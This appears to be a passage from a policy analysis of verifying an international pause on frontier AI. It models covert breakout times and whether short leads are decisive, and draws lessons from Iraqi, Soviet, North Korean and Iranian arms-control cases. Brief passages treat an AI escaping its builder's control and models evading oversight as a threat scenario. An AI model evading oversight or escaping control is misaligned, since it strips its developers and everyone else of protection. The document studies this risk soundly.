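All these estimates depend on how much research remains between present AI and the forbidden capability. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast is for AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028, but in the online discussion of Plan A, he gave a median of 2028 or 2029.

AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, which is one reason to expect rapid progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task each model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which cut the results for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current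 tasks, so its tests are least informative about the best models, which have already reached that level and matter most for a takeoff.

Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures call for caution because they rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

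These two findings are consistent. If every piece of research took the same time and AI finished its 26% instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace and 90% to increase it tenfold. The rise to 26% is therefore weak evidence that a takeoff has begun, and the lack of a doubling does little to rule out a fast one later.

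Shortages outside the laboratory could also slow progress. Readers of Plan A asked what would happen if investors lost patience, or if power connections, memory chips and chip factories could not keep up. Kokotajlo replied that these shortages already limit growth but, as far as his team can tell, not enough to prevent the growth in the scenario. Another reader expected high-quality training data to become the main constraint between 2028 and 2030. The team had chosen to leave data out of its model, though Kokotajlo said it should reconsider. He told Rodriguez that a data shortage matters less for AI research itself, because developers can generate a lot of the data.

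A reader with experience of industrial sites objected that robots would take much longer to build factories than AI researchers think, since even folding sheet metal is very hard to automate. This is a good reason to doubt the scenario's economic growth, but it is less relevant to a covert project, which could improve its software in a data centre without building any factories.

### Breakout times for an early deal and a late one

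A deal signed late in the takeoff would leave a covert project much less to do. A member of the AI Futures Project's team told a reader that secret projects look manageable if the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, as it does in the scenario, but much more worrying if it begins later.

Gan's model can show how much a covert project gains by starting with a copy of the best AI model at the time of the deal, although Gan does not make this calculation. Progress in Gan's model accelerates so sharply that most of the work is building the AI that makes the rest easy. A project that starts with a copy benefits from all the work already done.

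The table below shows how long each project would take to build AI that surpasses human scientists. It assumes that the world has 200 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, that half of them do AI research, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. The covert projects start with the best existing model, get no new chips or outside ideas, and lose no chips to wear. The overt violator waits until the world's compute has grown 100-fold, then seizes half of it and uses half of what it seizes for research.

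| Progress when the deal begins | Time left at full speed | Covert, 500,000 chips | Covert, 2.8 million chips | Overt, after 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has just automated engineering | 18 months | 37 years | 16 years | 4.5 months |
| Halfway | 3 months | 3.8 years | 19 months | 2 weeks |
| Three-quarters of the way | 1 month | 14 months | 6 months | 4 days |

The first covert figure is much longer than 14 years because it is the time needed to match 18 months of research in a race where developers keep adding chips. Developers would need about 32 months to do that research with the chips they had at the start, and the covert project works at 1/14 of that pace.

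These numbers are subject to the uncertainties discussed above. If the right comparison is one company with a tenth of the world's research compute, the covert times fall by a factor of about three, from 37 years to 12 and from 14 months to less than five. The length of the takeoff matters even more. The 37-year estimate falls to 14 years if full-speed development would take nine months instead of 18, and rises to more than 140 years if it would take 36 months.

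A government that signed early could spend months or years checking a suspected covert project, as long as nobody had stolen a better model or found a much more efficient algorithm. If it signed when three-quarters of the work was done, a well-supplied violator would need only six months to finish. If a response took two months, inspectors would have four months to find the project and convince their governments. Heinonen thought inspectors in Iran would need at least three months just to collect and test two rounds of samples from a hidden violation.

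In an overt breakout, a country expels inspectors and takes over its monitored data centres, so other governments have little doubt about what has happened. But even in the first row, they would have only four and a half months to respond, and in the other two rows the violator would finish before a two-month response could work.

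## Whether a lead of months would be decisive

A violator that finishes first still has to use its lead before others catch up. The harm from a missed violation, *M* in the threshold formula, therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months would be a decisive advantage. An advantage is decisive if it is so large, and can be used so quickly, that rivals can no longer protect their vital interests.

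People who think a lead of months would be decisive may have any of three outcomes in mind, and different evidence bears on each. The lead might give the violator military dominance, it might grow by itself until nobody could ever catch up, or the violator might build a system that escapes human control, so that nobody gains.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
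| A short lead gives military dominance | A new model soon yields weapons or sensors that can disarm a nuclear-armed state | Those weapons still take years to build, and rivals can watch the construction |
| A short lead becomes permanent | Followers fall further behind, in months, as AI does more of the research | Followers keep arriving a few months later |
| The system escapes control | Capable models evade oversight and developers cannot reliably stop them | Developers can predict and control models far more capable than today's |

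Some models assume that a lead would be decisive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), assumes that the first country to have an AGI that shares its aims will dominate every rival in every domain, and that the losers cannot retaliate. A country then gains nothing by waiting, because waiting does not make a global catastrophe any less likely. This result follows from the assumption, so it is not evidence that a lead would be decisive.

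### What a follower gains by passing the leader

Gan's main calculation assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the capability at which the leader paused. Gan points out that this assumption does not follow from the model of research. A follower that breaks out on the first day passes the leader at month 12, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches superhuman science first.

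The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Gan's equations imply how the lead would develop.

| Month | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Draws level | Still paused |
| 36 | About 21% of the way to superhuman science | Restarts |
| 37.9 | Loses the lead | Moves back in front |
| 39.6 | Still far from the finish | Finishes |

The follower is ahead for almost 26 months, but once the leader restarts, it needs less than two months to pass the follower again. The breakout benefits the follower only if it can use its lead at once, for example to force a concession before the leader restarts. Gan assumes that it can when setting the payoffs. If a decisive advantage meant finishing first, this breakout would not give the follower one.

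That is reassuring only if the rival is weak. By the same equations, a follower that started six months behind with as much compute as the leader would finish in month 19.7, more than 16 months before the scheduled restart.

### Agreements between equals

When two countries have equal capability, a violator is ahead from its first day, so Gan has to ask how far ahead it must get. A lead of Δ months counts as decisive if the secret programme must make as much progress as full-speed development makes in the first Δ months of the takeoff. If the breakout starts in month *d*, the other country's window is

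**(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)],**

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month. As in the main calculation, the agreement lasts only until the window falls to 6.89 months at the baseline monitoring cost.

| Lead that would be decisive | Window at the start | Window at month 12 | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never starts |
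| 9 months | 9.0 | 5.1 | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months (the whole takeoff) | 18.0 | 11.2 | Month 22.8 |

In the first row, six months falls short of the required window by less than a month. Gan's equations imply that an agreement could begin if monitoring cost about 13% less, and that it would last until about month 11 if monitoring cost half as much. Still, people who think a short lead would be decisive have the most to lose from a missed violation, and in this model they generally have the least chance of an agreement that deters one.

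Daley comes to a similar view about a more modest bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. He thinks the bargain appeals to both only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be durable and decisive, the country behind would welcome warnings, but the leader would refuse to give them because they would weaken its advantage.

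For this reason Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can borrow ideas about inspection, but some nuclear agreements also depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which they may not do in a race that might end in a monopoly. It helps if neither government can be certain that its lead would last, even without proof that leads fade. Their expectations could also change as AI improves, so disclosures that reassure a rival one year might alarm it the next.

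### How long leads last now

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen other models had since held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks, and none had held it for 100 days. Epoch records a change of leader even when the new model scores only slightly higher, so meaningful leads were probably somewhat longer.

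This turnover was among companies, whereas an agreement would be between countries. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. So the United States has been months ahead for years without gaining dominance over China or leaving it permanently behind. That is decent evidence about AI at past levels of capability, but weaker evidence about models that could do most AI research themselves.

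In Gan's model, the length of the lead strongly affects how much compute a rival can have when an agreement starts. If passing the leader is decisive and the rival learns nothing from the leader, Gan's equations imply that a rival four months behind must have less than 18% of the leader's compute. The limit rises to about 46% for a rival seven months behind, and a rival 14 months behind could have as much compute as the leader.

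Anyone can download open-weight models, so they limit how far a leader can get ahead of everyone else. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch suspects that its estimate understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

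A secret lead might last longer than any of these. Followers today can use the leader's products and read published research, but a covert project would give them neither. They might not know they had fallen behind. The index would not show such a lead either, because it covers only models with enough public test results.

Automated research would also widen the capability gap that each month of lead creates. In Gan's scenario of full-speed development, a rival seven weeks behind trails by about 2% of the distance from automated engineering to superhuman science at the start, and by about 35% when the leader finishes. But the rival still finishes seven weeks later, so the lead would be permanent only if it also grew in months or the leader used those weeks to stop its rival.

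The gap in months could grow if the leader's AI helped it acquire chips faster than anyone else, or if the rival depended on ideas that the leader had stopped sharing. Open models have fallen about a month further behind while companies have been automating more of their research, but such a small change could have many other causes.

### From a capable model to a disarmed rival

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a short lead would bring military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war. AI could give a country a large economic and military advantage without removing that limit. Nuclear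 deterrence protects only states that can retaliate or have an ally that can, so the same lead might be decisive against a country without either protection.

To escape the limit, a state would have to defeat its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani described three ways to do this: destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that can stop whatever survives.

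Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for wakes. But the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

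The attacker also needs to be nearly certain of destroying every target, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose it must destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, it has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. To raise this to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each target.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. If *π* is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking, the prize must be worth more than

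**[I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π.**

If we leave out *I*, an attacker with a 33% chance of success needs a prize worth twice the damage it would suffer if it failed. An attacker with a 95% chance needs a prize worth only about a nineteenth of that damage. So a large improvement in the attacker's chances could weaken deterrence well before success was certain, at least for a leader who trusted the estimate. Lalwani doubted that a president would trust an AI to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

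An attack on command networks might need less hardware. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems quickly. An article in Lawfare notes that nuclear weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. The article predicts that governments will harden their arsenals if AI seems about to neutralise them.

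Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case. Disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating design, testing and paperwork. But the country with the best model would still have to turn those savings into several enormous projects:

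- a dense network of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers
- underwater drones to follow the submarines, because satellites would spot them only intermittently
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop surviving missiles
- fast, precise missiles that can destroy silos before they launch, with small enough warheads to limit civilian deaths.

Pimpale's cost figures don't fully support the conclusion. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and defence becomes the better buy when the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The forecast tenfold fall would only make the two equally expensive. In the accounts Pimpale cites from two launch companies, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs two- or threefold. A tenfold cut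 would also require eliminating most of the cost of manufacturing. That may be possible, since Pimpale gives the example of a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 and contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that a lead of months would be decisive. Satellites and interceptors take years to build and launch at this scale, and other countries can see them in orbit. A rival seven months behind in AI would have its own automated engineers long before the network was complete, and could use them to build decoys, quieter submarines and more missiles. Pimpale's argument therefore works best for a large lead that lasts for years, so it again matters whether a short lead would grow.

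A fast takeoff could compress this timetable. *Superintelligence vs the second strike*, a post on LessWrong, argues that deterrence has survived partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses some of the same worry. It says it is unclear whether anyone could modify present systems to remove weaknesses that AI discovers, but adds that the United States has developed many alternatives that it never deployed and that do not share those weaknesses. It argues that with constant innovation the country could probably always keep some way to retaliate, though this would risk a destabilising arms race.

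AI-designed weapons need factories, launches and tests, and none of the arguments for a disarming strike shows how a country could finish all of this work in a few months. Lalwani and Winter-Levy treat a fast takeoff as the main uncertainty in their own position.

A lead could also do harm even if the leader could never use it. Pimpale expects governments that merely fear losing their deterrent to expand their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. They might also sabotage the leader's AI projects, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A missed violation could then lead to an unplanned nuclear war, even if the violator's AI was never good enough to disarm anyone.

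### If nobody can control the system

A surviving nuclear arsenal does not protect against an AI that escapes its builder's control. The builder would also be a victim, so it has less reason to cheat. In Gan's game, an unanswered breakout with a 20% risk of catastrophe is worth 3.2 to the violator, compared with 2.5 for complying. If that risk exceeds 34%, complying is the better choice even without inspectors. For a government that valued only strategic control, the threshold would be about 55%.

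A government that shared MIRI's fears would have little reason to break the agreement. The likely violator is a government that thinks its engineers can control what they build. If it is wrong, everyone suffers, and being only a few months behind does not protect other governments. Test results that both sides trust could therefore help prevent violations, as long as they changed the optimists' minds.

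In this case the harm depends on how far the violator gets and hardly at all on the length of its lead. In Gan's calibration, three-quarters of the danger of full-speed development comes in the second half of the distance to superhuman science. The weak follower that breaks out on the first day has covered only about a fifth of that distance after three years, so inspectors who missed it for a year or two might still prevent most of the harm. A violator with as much compute as the leader would cover the whole distance in less than 20 months.

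## What each error has cost in past arms control

Nobody has yet missed a violation of an agreement limiting frontier AI, or wrongly alleged one, so the record of the harm these errors cause comes from past arms control. In the four cases below, later evidence settled most of the facts.

| Case | What other governments believed | What was true | How long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 (missed violation) | Iraq had accounted for its nuclear material and was years away from a bomb | Iraq was building secret enrichment plants and, from August 1990, rushing to make one bomb | About nine years |
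| Soviet biological weapons (missed violation) | The Soviet Union might be cheating on a modest scale | It ran the largest biological weapons programme in history | About 14 years |
| Iraq in 2003 (false alarm) | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | It had no significant stocks left and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 | About 12 years |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea (false alarm) | North Korea might be hiding a reactor or a plutonium plant underground | The tunnels were empty | About nine months |

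### Iraq's secret enrichment plants

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Its engineers first tried to do this with giant electromagnets. The United States had used that method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. According to Baker, under the stronger agreements that followed, states also declare some buildings that hold no nuclear material, and it is politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspicious site.

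Iraq also tried a quicker route. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that inspectors were checking about every six months. Iraqi scientists hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. If they had begun just after an inspection, they might have processed the fuel before the next one. Cochran worried that the IAEA's deadlines left this kind of gap. American-led bombing in January 1991 ended the project.

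Even during the war, the coalition knew little about the programme. According to a survey commissioned by the US Air Force, the target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20.

The UN Security Council then gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq, and they dismantled what was left. The missed violation did other countries little direct harm because Iraq never finished a bomb, but that was mostly luck. Inspectors found the plants because Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait. If Saddam Hussein had invaded a few years later, he might have had a nuclear weapon to deter anyone from driving him out.

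### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders expanded their programme around the time they joined the treaty. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian drug and vaccine institutes. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

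Other governments got their best early warning from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington asked for an explanation the following year, and Moscow blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible, Meselson's team was able to study the outbreak in the city and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

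Western governments got better evidence in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The American and British governments raised it with Moscow in private, partly because they did not want to endanger Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or other arms talks. Foreign teams visited several sites from 1991, and Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. But the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories, so outsiders still cannot confirm that the violation ended completely.

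The Soviet biological weapons programme has no known victims apart from the people who died in accidents. Nitze's standard of military significance seems too lenient for this case. By that standard, missing the programme was perhaps tolerable, because the Soviet Union's rivals had nuclear weapons and a biological attack on them would have risked devastating retaliation. But an accident with smallpox could have killed people all over the world, including in the Soviet Union.

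Without inspectors, other governments also had trouble telling true accusations from false ones. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a poisonous "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined samples of the yellow spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. The United States never withdrew the charge, but it was probably wrong, and most outside scientists reject it. Washington made this accusation within two years of the one that was right, and Moscow denied both.

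Governments later tried and failed to add inspections to the treaty. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

### The mistaken case against Iraq

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002. That October, they jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it could make a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it bought enriched uranium abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Much of the argument was over aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges and the Energy Department's specialists thought were for rockets. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

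A missed violation can make a later false alarm more likely, and the two Iraqi errors are connected in this way. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. Analysts who remembered how much Iraq had hidden before the Gulf War tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. In the earlier example, one alarm raised a government's suspicion from 5% to 49%. If the government had started at 30% because the same country had fooled it before, the same alarm would have raised its suspicion to 89%.

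Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 to check the claims. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months rather than years to finish the main tasks. The invasion began on 20 March.

A defender of the decision could reply that Iraq had let the inspectors in only because an army was gathering on its borders, and the army could not wait there indefinitely. Anyone who uses the threat of force to obtain inspections faces this problem. But the agencies' own main estimate put an Iraqi bomb at least four years away, so a few more months of inspections would have used up little of the response window.

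About 4,500 American troops died in the Iraq war that followed. Cautious counts put violent civilian deaths above 100,000 by the time American forces left in 2011, and Congress had approved about $815 billion for the war by 2014. The false alarm did not cause all of this, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein and made further mistakes during the occupation. But the war would have been much harder to justify without the claims about weapons.

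### When attacking on weak evidence is rational

Leaders can start a mistaken war even if they reason correctly. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that might arm in secret and a rival that can attack before the new weapons are ready. The delay before the weapons are ready is much the same as breakout time. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake calls this delay the model's key innovation because it gives the rival an opportunity for a preventive war.

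If a rival can always see whether a state is arming, the two stay at peace. The state doesn't arm because it knows that arming would lead to an attack, so the rival has no reason to attack. But if the state has a chance of arming unnoticed, it may try to finish its weapons before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

A rival loses *V* if the state succeeds in arming, and *C* if it fights a war to prevent that. A mistaken attack loses the rival *C* and a justified one saves it *V* − *C*, so attacking is worthwhile for the rival when the probability that the state is arming is above *C* ÷ *V*. If *V* is 20 times *C*, that threshold is 5%.

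A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why some of these attacks hit innocent states. Suppose that a state that arms successfully takes 100 units from its rival. In a war, the rival loses 20 units and the state loses 50. Arming uses 10 of the state's units. If the state arms, the rival has a 50% chance of seeing it do so, and always attacks if it sees this.

If the rival never attacked without evidence, the state would gain 15 units on average by arming (half of 100, less half of 50, less 10), so it would always arm. But then the rival should always attack, and arming would be a waste. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. The state arms one time in three, and the rival attacks 60% of the time when it has seen no evidence.

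When the rival has seen nothing, the probability that the state is arming is 20%, exactly the threshold. Four out of five attacks without evidence therefore hit a state that was not arming. The result depends on how much a war would hurt the rival.

| Cost of war to the rival, as a share of the feared loss | How often the state arms | Attacks without evidence that hit an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
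| 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |

When a war would do the attacker little harm, the threat of it deters most arming, but attacks made without evidence are also more likely to be mistakes. So a government that develops precise ways to disable a data centre with little loss to itself might face fewer violations and still attack more innocent parties than guilty ones.

Better monitoring helps both sides in this example. If the rival's chance of seeing the state arm rises from 50% to 60%, the state no longer gains by arming, even if the rival attacks only when it has evidence. The rival then doesn't need to attack without evidence, and neither side has to fight.

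Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the invasion of Iraq. Lake had earlier put more weight on biased judgement and on American leaders' failure to consider the cost of governing Iraq after the war. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a leader can apply the right decision rule to wrong estimates. In late 2002 the White House budget director expected a war to cost $50–60 billion. If American leaders had feared a loss worth $1 trillion, a war costing $55 billion would have been justified at any probability of Iraqi rearmament above 5.5%, but one costing $815 billion only above 82%. Better cost estimates might not have prevented the war, though, since officials who were 90% sure that Iraq was rearming would have attacked at either cost.

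### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy agencies had found thousands of North Koreans digging a huge underground complex. Officials feared it would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. A secret plutonium site would have broken the deal, and some members of Congress wanted to stop funding the Framework.

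North Korea denied the charge and at first demanded $300 million to let Americans see the site, near the village of Kumchang-ri. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on visits. Washington also promised a large amount of food aid, which it said was not payment for access. That May, an American team spent several days measuring and photographing the tunnels. They found a large, unfinished and empty complex that was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for a plutonium plant. Because North Korea could have adapted it later, another team visited in 2000 and found it still empty.

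Checking the suspicion was cheap compared with acting on it. American food aid to North Korea in 1999 was worth about $220 million, roughly 1/3,700 of what Congress approved for the Iraq war. Even if all of that aid had been the price of access and had done no good as food, it would have been worth paying to cut the chance of a similar war by 0.03 percentage points.

North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, but the visit still worked, partly because the Americans were looking at the shape of the caverns, which could not be changed quickly. A violator could empty a secret data centre of chips in days and leave behind an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors of AI sites would therefore need much faster access, such as the 24 hours in MIRI's draft agreement.

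The visit also cleared only one site. Around the same time, North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan. In October 2002 American officials confronted it about uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners then stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, restarted its plutonium reactor and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The basic accusation was right, although American intelligence agencies later became less confident about how far the enrichment programme had got by 2002.

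In this case, the accusation was mostly correct, and the damage came from what followed. The freeze had been keeping North Korea from making more plutonium, and its collapse gave the country a faster route to a bomb than the centrifuges it had been hiding. People who wanted to stop the oil shipments gave up a limit that inspectors could verify, without having a way to stop what North Korea did next. They could reasonably answer that paying a known cheat would have encouraged others to cheat.

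### Iran and the use of breakout estimates

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are harder to classify. Israel justified them largely by how soon Iran could have a bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran might need a year or only a few months, but the public evidence did not show that it had decided to build one.

Different estimates measured different things.

| Question | Before the June 2025 strikes | After the strikes |
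|---|---|---|
| How much material did Iran have? | 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60%, enough for about 10 bombs if enriched further | The IAEA cannot verify where it is |
| How soon could Iran have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb? | Probably under a week | Unclear, since its known enrichment plants are destroyed or badly damaged |
| How soon could it have a finished bomb? | Three to six months | Nine months to a year |
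| Was it trying to build one? | The IAEA had no credible indications of a current weapons programme | The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material |

The estimates for a finished bomb come from American intelligence agencies, by way of unnamed sources quoted in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. They are therefore less reliable than the IAEA's figures for declared material.

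The IAEA reported on 31 May 2025 that three undeclared sites in Iran had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But it found "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. They believed Iran had halted its warhead work in 2003, while Israel thought Iran had secretly kept important parts of it.

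There were still good reasons to suspect Iran. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in iran* (2025) notes that the agency was still waiting for explanations of uranium traces found years earlier at two sites. Uranium enriched to 60% also has no obvious peaceful use in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

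The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The bombing made that impossible. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

### What the strikes did to the warning time

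The strikes roughly doubled or tripled the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. According to The Straits Times, the estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war, partly because American forces had mostly attacked conventional targets. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. But Iran may have lost more time than estimated. David Albright, a former inspector, pointed out that Israel had killed leading Iranian scientists, whose practical knowledge would be hard to replace.

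A longer breakout time is useful only if somebody notices the breakout. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day before the strikes. Suppose inspectors would have noticed missing uranium within two weeks, which was Heinonen's estimate for a violation Iran did not try to hide. With a breakout time of three to six months, other governments would have had two and a half to five and a half months left to respond. Without inspectors, and with a breakout time of nine to twelve months, they would have to discover the breakout within about six and a half months to have as long to respond.

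Intelligence agencies might manage that, since Israel has repeatedly got spies into Iran's nuclear programme. If the agencies took longer, the strikes would have reduced the warning time despite lengthening the breakout time.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, according to the agency's chronology in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). But European governments had restored UN sanctions in late September, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November.

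A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi reported on 13 November that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though it had not found that Iran did so. Inspectors had lost track of about 8,600 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels, in addition to the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. They had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant.

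*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the strikes had caused the agency to lose track of the material. *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* (Mehr News Agency) reports that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites. Iran's nuclear chief made a similar argument ten days later, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

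The incentive Najafi describes is real, though his explanation is also convenient for a government that may have something to hide. If an inspector's report can help an attacker choose targets or justify a strike, the inspected country has a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not it is cheating. Iran also argued that an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise to protect confidential information. Agreements on AI that rely on both inspectors and paid informants could run into the same problem.

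### How to count the Iranian case

If Iran was about to build a bomb, the strikes may have prevented a missed violation. If it wanted only the option of building one, the strikes were closer to a false alarm, although Iran had broken some of its reporting obligations either way. Breakout time measures only capability, so it could not show which of these Iran intended.

The aftermath of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a reason not to judge the strikes too soon. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein into the much larger secret programme that followed. For several years, an observer could have called the raid a success because the reactor was gone and no inspector had found the new plants.

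Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead in the 12 days of fighting in 2025, and Israel lost about 30 people. During the second war, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. That July, American analysts expected continued strikes to do little to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The second war had other aims, so only part of the harm it caused can be attributed to the dispute over breakout.

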